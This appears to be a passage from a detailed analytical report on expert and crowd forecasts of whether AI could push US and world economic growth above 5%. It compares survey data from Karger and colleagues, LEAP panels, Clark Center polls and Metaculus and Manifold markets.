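For 2025–2029, the economists' median forecasts for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth are 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.0%. A normal curve fitted to these has a standard deviation of 1.17 points. Growth of 5% is 2.1 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of exceeding it is about 2%. For 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, the percentiles are 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%. The standard deviation doubles to 2.34 points, 5% is 0.64 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of exceeding it is about 26%.

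Estimating the chance of growth above 5% in 2045–2049 from the unconditional forecasts requires almost no curve fitting. The 90th percentile for economists, superforecasters and the public is exactly 5.0%, so the typical member of each group sees a 10% chance of higher growth. The table's approximations for all four groups are calculated from the published percentiles, and Karger and colleagues do not report them.

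| Chance of growth above 5%, typical member | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2% | 16% | 10% | 26% |
| AI experts | 2% | 22% | 11% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 20% | 10% | 33% |
| General public | 1% | 17% | 10% | 39% |

The normal curve is symmetric, but many of these forecasts have a longer tail on the high side. Fitting the curve to only the upper half of the economists' rapid-scenario forecast raises the estimate from 26% to 29%, so the error from assuming symmetry is probably a few percentage points.

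The bigger problem is that the typical member's forecast can differ from the pooled distribution, which gives weight to people with unusual views. For 2025–2029, the economists' pooled distribution has the same median as the typical economist's forecast, 2.5%, but its standard deviation is 1.49 points. This puts the chance of growth above 5% at about 5%, compared with 2% for the typical economist. In the rapid scenario for the same period, a quarter of the pooled distribution lies above 4.72% and a tenth above 6.42%. Interpolating between these points gives about a 22% chance of growth above 5%, compared with 16% for the typical economist.

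Pooling matters most for the AI experts. A quarter of them gave an unconditional median of at least 5.5% for 2045–2049, so each of them sees a better than even chance of growth above 5%. Even if all the other AI experts saw no chance of it, the group's average would be at least 12.5%, which is more than the typical member's 11%. Including the others' actual forecasts probably brings the average close to 20%.

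Karger and colleagues do show how much of each pooled distribution lies above 10% growth:

| Pooled chance of growth above 10% | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.5% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 3.4% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 2.0% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

Without assuming a scenario, every group puts the chance for 2025–2029 at 0.1% or less. Economists consider an economic collapse or a long slump much more likely than a boom of this size. Their pooled unconditional chance that US output will be smaller at the beginning of 2050 than at the beginning of 2045 is 7.2%, eight times their chance of growth above 10%. In the rapid scenario the two are about equal, at 4.4% and 5.0%. (Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% for any percentile at which human economic activity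 would have ceased.)

These upper tails are probably too thin, because Karger and colleagues used normal curves for the individual forecasts. Such a curve can't represent someone who expects 4% growth but sees a real chance of 20%. The AI experts' 10.4% also looks slightly low, because a quarter of them gave a median of 10% or more, which alone implies a pooled chance of about 12%. The fitted sample leaves out two of the 47 AI experts, which may explain part of the difference.

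Karger and colleagues also capped the distributions at 10% growth when measuring spread, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. The cap doesn't change how much probability lies above 5%, but it counts a forecast of 30% growth as 10%. A quarter of the AI experts put their 90th percentile for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario at 15.9% or higher, so the capped figures are a poor guide to how seriously AI experts take explosive growth.

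### What the scenarios leave open

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, which fits neither growth period well. The first period ends almost a year earlier, at the beginning of 2030. It also includes 2025, which was mostly over when the survey began. Output grew by 2.1% that year, so growth would have to average 5.7% from 2026 to 2029 to reach an average of 5% over the whole period. Firms would need to get enormous gains from AI before it reached the abilities in the rapid scenario. A forecast of 3.3% under those conditions is not especially pessimistic about AI, since it implies that growth picks up by almost a percentage point within a few years.

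The scenarios end 14 years before the second period begins, so respondents had to guess what would happen in between. AI could progress slowly until 2030 and still do nearly all human work by 2045. Rapid progress until 2030 could be followed by a long plateau, or by systems far more capable than any the scenarios describe. Someone who expects AI to reach the same level by 2045 in every scenario should give nearly the same growth forecast in each, however large they think AI's effect will be.

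The economists' probabilities suggest that sustained 5% growth by mid-century depends less on what AI can do in 2030 than on what happens afterwards, which the survey did not ask about. The economists give the rapid scenario a 14% chance and, within it, growth above 5% in 2045–2049 a chance of about 26%. The product is less than 4%, but their total chance of such growth is about 10%, so more than half of it must come from worlds in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow or moderate. In 2025–2029, by contrast, the rapid scenario accounts for practically all of the chance of growth above 5% (14% × 16% ≈ 2%). These products are rough because they mix averages with medians, but the difference between the two periods is large.

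The survey also did not ask when growth would first reach 5%. The economists' 10% for 2045–2049 is therefore only a lower limit on the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2049, and it does not imply a median date.

Karger and colleagues hope that the results will eventually show whose forecasts deserve more trust. The unconditional growth forecasts for 2025–2029 can't help much, because the four group medians lie between 2.4% and 2.5%. The groups differ most about growth in the rapid scenario in 2045–2049, and those forecasts can be scored only if that scenario comes true. The scenarios themselves will provide a better early test at the end of 2030, when it is clear which one came closest.

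## Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy

Two people with different growth forecasts for the 2040s may expect different AI, or they may expect the same AI but disagree about its effect on the economy. If they expect different AI, a few more years of progress or stagnation should bring their forecasts closer together. If they disagree about the economy, they could see the same AI arrive and still give dates for 5% growth that are decades apart.

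The economist Tom Cunningham, who compiled the 2025 list of published forecasts, thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how AI will develop rather than about the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this on their survey data and concluded the opposite. Both can be right, because they studied different groups. But the survey result is weaker than its headline numbers suggest.

### Published forecasts assume very different AI

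Published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap in projected US output at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035 and attributes it to three assumptions that can already be tested. Cunningham gives a simpler explanation, quoted by Karger and colleagues: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He uses "economics" to mean AI's current effect on the economy, how fast firms adopt it, and how easily its output can replace what people produce.

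A few of the 14 forecasts on his list show why this is plausible:

| Forecast | What AI does in it | Effect on annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years | Adds 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton | Affects about 10% of GDP, perhaps 15% within two decades | Adds 0.15 points |
| Goldman Sachs | Could replace up to a quarter of current work, excluding outdoor and physical labour | Adds 1.5 points |
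| Korinek and Suh | Does every task within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% |
| GATE | Does most tasks within two decades | Growth reaches 30% |

However, a list like this can't isolate the effect of assumptions about AI, because each author chose them together with assumptions about the economy. Acemoglu's 4.6% combines what AI can do with how much of it firms will use. Aghion and Bunel put higher numbers into his formula and got a result about ten times as large. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that difference comes from the share of tasks exposed to AI, a third from the share of exposed tasks that firms automate, and the rest from the saving on each task. The share that firms automate is at least partly an economic assumption. The Bank for International Settlements started from the same 1.5 points a year as Goldman Sachs and reached about 2.5 by adding investment and links between industries,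 so the difference between those two estimates is entirely economic.

Economic assumptions matter a good deal among the cautious forecasts, but the jump from those forecasts to growth of 18% or 30% comes mostly from assuming that AI can do nearly everything.

Individual forecasters also disagree, some about AI and others about the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett both worked on GATE, so they presumably agree on much of the economics. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, written by someone who had not heard the recording, Barnett expects AI to transform growth in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 to 35 or more. They disagree about whether AI's general ability to act on its own is much harder to achieve than specialised intelligence. In *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, another of GATE's developers, assume that AI can do most cognitive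 work and debate what would then happen to economic growth.

### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues could separate the two questions because each respondent gave both the probability of each AI scenario and the growth they expected in it. Their method relies on the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. If Y is growth and S is the scenario, the law is

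V(Y) = E[V(Y | S)] + V(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average variance of growth within a scenario. The second is how much expected growth varies between scenarios. Each term then splits into individual forecasters' uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters.

| Share of variance in growth forecasts | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 | AI experts, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
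| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario arrives | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario arrives | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Most of the variance comes from individual forecasters' uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. They are very unsure how fast the economy will grow, even when told which scenario to assume. Karger and colleagues set that uncertainty aside and find that, in economists' forecasts for 2025–2029, disagreement about growth within a scenario is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will occur. They conclude that economists differ mainly over what AI would do to the economy.

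### Why small expected effects matter

The decomposition uses only two scenarios, the rapid one and a combination of the slow and moderate ones. With two scenarios, the variance between them is

p(1 − p)d²

where p is the average probability of the rapid scenario and d is the gap in expected growth between the two. Economists put p at 0.14. Their median growth forecast for 2025–2029 is 3.3% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% unconditionally, which suggests a d of about 0.8 points:

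0.14 × 0.86 × 0.8² ≈ 0.08

The total variance is about 2.2, so the scenarios account for a few percent of it. (The fitted curves imply a gap closer to one point, which gives the published 5%.) If economists expected the rapid scenario to raise growth by eight points, the same formula would put the variance between scenarios at 7.7, a hundred times as much. Uncertainty about which scenario will occur would then account for nearly 80% of the total variance.

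Disagreement about which scenario arrives equals the variance of the forecasters' probabilities times d², so it also quadruples when the gap d doubles. If economists kept their present probabilities and still disagreed as much about growth within each scenario, the published shares imply that the two kinds of disagreement would be equal at a gap of about seven percentage points. At any larger gap, disagreement about which scenario arrives would be greater. In Korinek and Suh's model, the gap between AGI and business as usual is about 16 points.

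Karger and colleagues show the same thing with a worked example. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth in it and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth in it and 2.4% otherwise. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 11% of the variance, while disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for only 3%.

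When people expect AI to have little effect on growth, their disagreements about its arrival, however large, can add little to their disagreement about growth. The result still holds for these economists, whose growth forecasts would barely converge if they learned today which scenario will happen. But it depends on the small effect they expect, so it can't be extended to people who expect a large one.

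### What counts as disagreement about the economy

The 16.1% also includes some disagreement about AI. Economists differ most over whether progress will be slow or moderate. A quarter of them give the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and another quarter give it more than 60%. Because the decomposition combines those two scenarios, it counts this as disagreement about growth within a scenario. The effect is probably modest, since median growth for 2025–2029 is 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. A rough calculation suggests that disagreement over which of the two will occur accounts for about 1% of total variance. Counting it as disagreement about AI would make that share several times larger than the published 0.3%, but disagreement about growth within a scenario would still be about ten times as large.

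The timing of the scenarios is a bigger problem for the 2045–2049 forecasts. The scenarios end in 2030, so two economists who agree about AI in 2030 but expect very different AI in 2045 appear in the decomposition as disagreeing about the economy. The AI experts' answers suggest that this matters. In the slow scenario, their median growth forecast exceeds the economists' by 0.3 points for 2025–2029 (2.3% against 2.0%) and by 0.6 points for 2045–2049 (2.6% against 2.0%). It seems more likely that the gap widens because AI experts expect more progress after 2030 than economists do, rather than because the two groups have different views about the effects of slow AI.

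Weighting each group's median growth forecasts for 2045–2049 by the probabilities it gave the 2030 AI scenarios yields growth of about 3.7% for AI experts and 2.6% for economists. Using the economists' probabilities for both groups lowers the AI experts' figure by only about 0.04 percentage points. Different views on AI in 2030 therefore explain almost none of the gap, though the groups' views on AI in the 2040s might explain a lot of it.

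The 2025–2029 forecasts have the opposite problem, because that period ends before the date the scenarios describe. Even forecasters who expect enormous effects in the long run have little reason to forecast a large gap so soon.

Karger and colleagues say in their abstract that the disagreement is about the effects of "highly capable AI systems". But of the 16.1% for 2025–2029, 10.5 points come from the combined slow and moderate scenario and only 5.6 from the rapid one. Some of the 10.5 points must be disagreement about the US economy that would exist without AI. Economists disagree more in the rapid scenario, which has only a 14% probability but accounts for about a third of the total.

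Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that if respondents pictured the scenarios differently, this would look like disagreement about the economy. They think the effect is small because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction. That reasoning applies to the mix of abilities people had in mind, but applies less to whether they imagined AI just past the border between the moderate and rapid scenarios or far beyond it.

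### Excluded answers and fitted curves

Respondents gave full sets of percentiles only for their unconditional forecast and for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues therefore had to infer each person's distribution for the combined slow and moderate scenario. For one forecaster,

unconditional variance = p × rapid variance + (1 − p) × other variance + p(1 − p)d²

and solving this for the "other variance" sometimes gives a negative number, which is impossible. They dropped those answers.

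Fairly ordinary answers can fail this test. For example, a forecaster might give the rapid scenario a 20% chance and put the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth at 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.0% unconditionally, and at 0.7%, 3.7% and 6.7% in the rapid scenario. With normal curves, the unconditional variance is 1.37. But the rapid scenario's own variance contributes 1.10 and the gap between the scenarios contributes 0.36, which makes 1.46 even before adding the variance within the other scenarios. These answers could be consistent if the forecaster's distributions weren't normal, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the fitting procedure may be responsible for some of the failures.

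For growth, the test removed 7% of economists' answers for 2025–2029 and 16% for 2045–2049. It removed 22% and 13% of AI experts' answers, and around 40% of the public's in both periods. (The paper's text gives a range of 11% to 21% for economists across all questions and periods, but its table gives 6% to 16%.) People are most likely to fail the test if they think rapid AI is fairly likely and expect it to change growth a lot or make growth much less certain. Dropping them biases the results towards a small role for AI's arrival. The test removed so few economists' answers for 2025–2029 that the bias is unlikely to overturn a ratio of 50 to one.

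The results for AI experts are less secure because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when measuring spread. The AI experts' figures for 2045–2049 imply a d of only about 1.2 points, although their median forecast is 5.3% in the rapid scenario and 3.0% unconditionally. The cap is probably part of the reason d is so low. Some AI experts expect a very large effect, and the decomposition can't show how much their disagreement about AI's arrival matters.

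### The reasons that respondents gave

Karger and colleagues used a language model to identify the main themes in respondents' written explanations of their forecasts, and checked the themes by hand. Economists who expected modest growth despite powerful AI most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably.

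Many also expected physical bottlenecks, because energy and chips are in limited supply and data centres take years to build. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote. Others cited an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, climate change and political instability. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has. In the rapid scenario, respondents also worried about social unrest, war, many people leaving the workforce, and humanity losing control of AI.

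Only some of these reasons explain why economists expect such a small difference between the scenarios. Ageing and trade wars lower growth whether AI progress is slow or rapid, so they can explain a low forecast but not a small difference. Slow diffusion, bottlenecks and unrest can explain the small difference because they limit how much the economy gains from better AI.

Domestic investment counts towards GDP as soon as it happens, so one argument in Karger and colleagues' summary is only partly right. The argument is that some of the delay comes from firms shifting money towards computing and data centres, which won't raise GDP until productivity improves. The delay does apply to productivity and to spending on imported equipment.

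Karger and colleagues report that, among the fifth of respondents with the highest unconditional forecasts for 2025–2029, some expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs before 2030 that would outweigh any demographic or political obstacle. Others thought GDP might stop being a useful measure, because it is unclear whether production in space would count as American, or because the US might no longer exist. More cautious respondents also took seriously the possibility that AI could speed up scientific discovery. One economist expected a moderate effect on productivity that would vary little across scenarios, but wrote that an acceleration of scientific discovery "would be a game changer".

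Karger and colleagues think these explanations support their result, because the reasons economists emphasise concern history, institutions and the economy more than AI itself. But people asked to explain a growth forecast naturally write about the economy, especially when they have already forecast AI progress in a separate question.

Economists who expect faster AI progress also seem to expect larger economic effects from it. Those who give the rapid scenario an above-median probability have a median growth forecast of 3.0% for 2045–2049, compared with 2.5% for the rest. If they assume the rapid scenario, the two groups' medians are 4.0% and 3.3%. The ranges overlap a lot.

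### Did economists take the rapid scenario at face value?

One possible explanation for economists' modest growth forecasts in the rapid scenario is that many of them didn't really imagine the world it describes.

Economists' labour force forecasts offer some evidence about why they disagree on growth. About 23% of economists forecast growth of at least 5% for 2025–2029 in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force by 2050 in that scenario is 46.6%, compared with 58.0% among the other economists. The 58.0% figure is almost the same as the 58.3% that economists expect unconditionally. So most economists apparently expect that AI able to do most jobs would push few additional people out of the workforce. The 46.6% figure is imprecise because only 15 economists in the high-growth group gave usable answers to both questions.

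In the rapid scenario, the median economist also expects generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, and with 62% in 2050. The other 38% of working hours would still get no help from AI two decades after it became better than people at most things. This could be consistent with the scenario, since the same economists expect 57% of the labour force to be in care and service jobs by 2050, up from 46% today. If customers or the law reserve those jobs for humans, this is another case of the bottleneck argument, which is a view about the economy.

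A reader commenting on Karger and colleagues' summary of the survey finds the 14% probability too low, given how far robots have already spread. The reader argues that economists think of AI as a way of speeding up existing work, and expects the larger change to come from warehouses, factories and farms designed around autonomous machines, without the layouts, shifts and layers of management that human workers need.

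The higher probability given by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel lends some support to the first objection, but that objection makes little difference to expected growth. The second matters more for 5% growth, and economists partly answer it in their written reasons. They cite the time it takes to reorganise firms as a main cause of delay, so at least some of them have considered the redesign of workplaces and expect it to be slow.

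Karger and colleagues consider similar objections. They accept that respondents may have relied too much on past growth and that the rapid scenario may not capture the most extreme beliefs in the AI industry. But they point out that the written explanations repeatedly give reasons why highly capable AI would not transform growth quickly. This is decent evidence that many respondents considered the scenario and rejected the conclusion that AI companies draw from it, though it can't show how many pictured something weaker than the description.

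### Different groups, different disagreements

Cunningham's claim fits published forecasts fairly well, at least when their estimates are very far apart. Forecasters' assumptions range from AI that affects a twentieth of all tasks to AI that does every task, and forecasters at the top of the range expect AI to multiply growth. For people like Erdil and Barnett, who expect an enormous effect once AI is capable enough, the main question is when that will be.

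The economists in the survey, by contrast, hold varied views about AI in 2030, but most expect even the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth, so their views on AI hardly affect their forecasts. Karger and colleagues' finding is convincing for this group in 2025–2029, but less so for 2045–2049, because AI could progress a lot before then.

Neither claim directly covers the most important disagreement for the 5% mark, between these economists and the people who build models of full automation. Much of the gap between the economists' 3.5% in the rapid scenario and Korinek and Suh's 18% is probably a disagreement about economics. But in such models, growth differs enormously between automating most tasks and automating all of them, and the survey covered only the first case. A better test would be to give forecasters a description of AI in 2044 that specifies which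 tasks still need people, then ask them about growth over the following five years.

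## Other panels, prediction platforms and individual forecasters

There seems to be no survey or forecasting-website question on when the US will first sustain 5% growth. The closest question with a date as its answer is Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020), which is about the combined GDP of all countries. In June 2025, the median answer was December 2052. A quarter of the probability lay before December 2037 and a quarter after 2123, including about 20% after 2170 (effectively never).

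This milestone is somewhat harder to reach than 5% growth in the US. If world output normally grows by about 3% a year, a decade of 6% growth would leave it 33% higher than normal growth would, compared with 27% for the US milestone. A ten-year average also rises slowly when growth speeds up, so if the world met the milestone in 2052, it would probably have completed its first five-year run of 5% growth before then.

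Only 36 people answered the Metaculus question, and they seem to expect something like sustained 5% growth by about 2050. Related questions suggest, however, that Metaculus users are thinking of a different event from the one economists consider.

### A gradual rise or a sudden jump

Metaculus also collects dates for a much more extreme event, the first year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak. In October 2025, the related questions listed under Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) showed a median of January 2055 among 114 forecasters, with quartiles of December 2035 and 2123. These dates are almost the same as those for the 6% decade.

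Someone who expects growth to rise gradually should give a much earlier date for 6% than for 30%, but the dates would be close together if growth jumped. Eight years at 3% followed by two years at 30% average 7.9% a year, so an economy that went straight from 3% to 30% growth would pass both milestones within two years.

On another question from the same list, users gave a 43% chance that world output will double within some four-year period before 2050, which requires growth of 19% a year. Such a doubling would also bring average growth over a decade above 6% a year, even if output didn't grow in the other six years. Interpolating between the quartiles of the 6% question gives about a 45% chance of such a decade by 2050. Four-year doublings account for nearly all of that 45%, which leaves almost no probability for steady growth of 7% a year through the 2040s.

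The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey see things differently. The typical economist gives a 10% chance to US growth above 5% in 2045–2049, but the group's pooled chance of growth above 10% is only 0.9%. So the two groups picture different events. Metaculus users mostly expect growth to pass 5% on its way to something much higher, while most economists who allow for 5% growth expect it to stop well short of 10%. (The comparison is rough, since different people answered each Metaculus question and the readings are from different months.)

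### Growth after AGI

Metaculus users have also forecast growth assuming that AGI arrives. For Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024), the median in June 2025 was 9.45%, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 3.9% to 23.3%. Interpolating between the lower quartile and the median gives about a 70% chance of growth above 5%. The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey gave the US a lower chance, about 54%, in the rapid scenario.

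Only 32 people had answered, and the title could mean either average growth over the five years after AGI arrives or the growth rate at the end of those five years. If firms need a few years to put AGI to use, the rate at the end should be much higher than the average.

A larger group of 174 forecasters gave a 58% chance that, if human-level AI arrives, world output will grow by at least 30% in one of the following 15 years. That is close to the 50% chance of explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu gave, but their estimate covers the whole century.

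The Metaculus question *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) covers the delay between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% above its previous peak. The median in October 2025 was 3.4 years, with quartiles of −1.6 and 13.7. A positive number presumably means that the boom follows AGI, although the title puts "before" first. If so, users put a quarter of the probability on a boom starting at least 1.6 years before AGI, so some must think that less capable AI would be enough to cause one.

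Some of the answers seem implausible. In March 2025, 4.9% of the probability lay below −50, which would mean a boom more than 50 years before AGI. Perhaps a few users reversed the sign or entered a carelessly wide range.

The forecast on the delay question gives slightly better than even odds of a 25% year within five years of AGI, while the median forecast on the question about growth five years after AGI is only 9.45%. Both could be right if the second question is about average growth over the five years, since one year at 25% and four at 3% average just 7%.

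### How little thin questions can show

Two other estimates of the chance of 30% growth in a single year before 2100 clearly conflict. In August 2026, the 52 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* had a median of 11.3% for the best single year this century and an upper quartile of 28.9%, which puts the chance of a 30% year slightly below 25%. Interpolating the date forecasts for the first 30% year gives about two thirds. News about AI is unlikely to explain the difference, because the lower estimate came ten months later, and AI improved quickly in that time.

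The answers to closely related questions have also moved in opposite directions. Metaculus had these medians in October 2024, a year before the later readings:

| Question | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First year with world output 30% above its previous peak | March 2051 | January 2055 |
| Chance that world output doubles within four years before 2050 | 34% | 43% |
| Years between AGI and a 25% rise in world output | 3.4 | 3.4 |

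The forecast date for explosive growth moved almost four years later on the first measure, but its estimated probability rose on the second. When only a few dozen people answer each question, a handful of new forecasts, or old ones left without updates, can produce changes like these.

In the extreme case, only one person had made the "community prediction" for Metaculus' *What will be the annualized real US GDP growth rate from 2027 to 2030?* (2024). It was 3.5%, with a quarter of the probability above 5.06%, but with a single forecaster it is not a useful community forecast for the 5% milestone.

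Manifold, a website where people bet play money, has a market that closely matches sustained 5% growth. *Will US Real GDP accelerate dramatically over 2023-2026?* pays out if US output in the last quarter of 2026 is at least 21.55% higher than four years earlier, which is 5% a year. In April 2026, the price implied a 4% chance. But output had grown by roughly 2.5% a year in the first three years, so it would have needed to grow by about 13% in the fourth. The true chance was close to zero. Low probabilities on such markets are often too high because traders gain very little by tying up play money for months to correct them.

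Manifold and Metaculus partly agree on explosive growth. In May 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2035?* put the chance at 25%, close to what the Metaculus dates imply. In July 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of such growth before 2043 at 45%, while the Metaculus dates imply about 34%. The agreement adds little evidence because the same kinds of people use both sites and can see each other's forecasts.

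People who choose to answer questions about growth after AGI probably take the idea more seriously than most economists do. They also have little to gain from accuracy on questions that may not resolve for decades. Their forecasts are decent evidence that this self-selected group considers explosive growth plausible, but the exact dates deserve almost no weight.

### The Clark Center's economists

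Only two of the well-known economists Karger and colleagues invited completed their survey. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls such economists in the US and Europe. Its questions take minutes rather than a working day, so busy people are more likely to answer them.

In late 2025, as the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports, it asked both panels whether, within ten years, AI adoption would make income per person grow substantially faster in the US and Western Europe, after inflation. The results give more weight to panellists who felt more confident:

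| Answer | US panel | European panel |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 4% | 2% |
| Agree | 42% | 42% |
| Uncertain | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | 8% | 6% |

Very few of these economists were confident that AI's effect would be small. This differs slightly from Karger and colleagues' survey, where the median economist expected almost no change in growth. But the question has no threshold for "substantial", and an increase that an economist calls substantial may be far too small to produce 5% growth.

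Olivier Blanchard, of the Peterson Institute, agreed with the statement. He thought it more likely than not that AI would raise productivity growth by at least half a percentage point, though not necessarily output growth. A half-point rise in output growth from 2.5% would bring it only to 3%, so an economist could agree with the statement and still think sustained 5% growth extremely unlikely.

Acemoglu disagreed, arguing that large effects require applications that raise productivity, that these do not exist yet, and that complex organisations will take time to adopt them. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago expected substantial gains but thought official data would understate them at first and overstate them later. If he is right, measured growth could reach 5% some years after true growth does, or reach it briefly even if true growth never does.

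Even the word "increase" is ambiguous. In another poll of European economists by the Kent Clark Center, John Vickers of Oxford wrote that he took it to mean an increase relative to a world without AI, but someone else might compare future growth with past growth. If AI adds half a percentage point to growth while ageing subtracts the same amount, someone using Vickers's reading should agree that growth will increase, and someone comparing it with the past should disagree. In the same poll, Karl Whelan of University College Dublin thought the effect was probably positive but doubted that anyone could know it would be substantial. He pointed out that the internet raised productivity growth for only a few years.

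### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives numerical forecasts instead of levels of agreement. Its February 2026 round repeated some of Karger and colleagues' questions and had 231 experts: 54 economists, 51 computer scientists and 126 people in AI companies and other AI-related roles. Economists made up 23% of the experts, compared with 57% in the main survey, so the two surveys' headline figures for "experts" come from quite different groups.

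For 2025–2029, LEAP's central forecasts are close to the main survey's, but its upper tails are fatter:

| Group, 2025–2029 | 90th percentile, main survey | 90th percentile, LEAP | Rapid-scenario median, main survey | Rapid-scenario median, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| AI experts | 4.4% | 5.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Computer scientists | not surveyed | 5.8% | not surveyed | 5.0% |
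| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| General public | 3.9% | 5.2% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

In the unconditional forecasts, the typical LEAP economist gives a 10% chance of growth above 5%, about five times the chance given by the typical economist in the main survey, even though both have a central forecast of 2.5%. LEAP's economists also have a lower 10th percentile, 0.6% instead of 1.0%. If they thought rapid AI progress was more likely, that could explain their higher upper tail but not their lower 10th percentile, so they seem to be less certain in general.

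A 10% chance looks too high, given the slow start in 2025. Some respondents may have picked 5% as a round number for an unusually good outcome.

Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part in both surveys, reports that LEAP's longer-term forecasts are for average growth from 2030 to 2050. Karger and colleagues compare them with their own forecasts for 2045–2049. If he is right, the earlier comparison between the two surveys pairs a 20-year average with a five-year one.

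The LEAP forecasts would then be stronger claims than they appear. The panel's AI experts have a median of 6.0% in the rapid scenario, which would raise output by a third over five years but more than triple it over 20. If growth averages at least 5% over 20 years, it must also average at least 5% over some five-year period within them. So the typical AI expert on the panel would see a better than even chance that the US meets the milestone before 2050, given rapid progress by 2030. The computer scientists' median of 5.5% implies the same. None of the expert panels comes closer than this to dating the milestone.

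A later round of LEAP, in June and July 2026, covered growth outside the US. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing at 5% a year in 2050. These economies have grown at about 2% a year for the past two decades. The median expert also sees a 10% chance that growth will be at least 10%.

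For emerging and developing economies, the median growth forecast is close to 6%, even with rapid AI progress. These economies grew by 4.4% in 2025 and by nearly 6% a year in the 2000s. Some respondents thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, removing the factory jobs through which poorer countries have usually developed. That would reverse the pattern in which poorer countries grow fastest by catching up.

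Together, the two medians imply world growth of between 5% and 6% in the rapid scenario. The Metaculus median for growth after AGI is much higher, at 9.45%. Part of the gap may come from the different conditions, since AI could fit the rapid scenario's description in 2030 without every forecaster calling it AGI. But LEAP's forecasts are for 2050, which gives AI 20 more years to improve, so the gap is more likely to reflect who answered and how much each group thinks AI can change the economy.

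### A superforecaster who expects 32% a year

Group medians hide outlying forecasts. The superforecaster behind Bayesian Investor told LEAP that he expected US growth to average 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 11% and 85%. Even his 10th percentile is more than double the 5% threshold. Over 20 years, output would multiply by about 260 at 32% a year and by about eight at 11%.

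He gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance, which he says was the highest of any superforecaster in the main survey. This explains little of his growth forecast, because he gave the moderate scenario almost the same chance and expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s in both scenarios. A delay of a few years would hardly change his forecast for 2050.

His main argument is that human-level AI amounts to very rapid population growth, so labour would no longer limit output. The economy could then grow about as fast as it could build robots, and he notes that manufacturing can grow by well over 20% a year. Korinek and Suh's model has the same mechanism but a lower growth rate. The evidence from manufacturing is weaker than it looks, because a single industry can grow that fast by drawing workers, materials and energy from the rest of the economy, which the economy as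 a whole can't do.

Land could also limit growth. At 32% growth a year, output would reach Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold land limit in under 17 years, unless each piece of land produced much more. He does say growth might move off the planet.

His second argument is about adoption. Economists usually assume that existing firms will take a long time to reorganise around AI. He expects AI to start and mostly run new companies, which would face few of the usual constraints on hiring and would replace the slow firms. If he is right, a forecast of slow adoption is partly a forecast that AI won't be capable enough to run a company. This is a good objection to treating capability and adoption as separate, as the formula with q and L does. But new companies would still need customers, permits, factories and power.

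He suspects that many respondents imagined rapid AI progress until 2030 and then a halt. He quotes one economist from the survey whose explanation partly supports this. The economist expected AI to raise growth most while firms were adopting it, and less afterwards. If the boom came in 2040–2045, growth in 2045–2050 would probably be much lower than if the boom came later.

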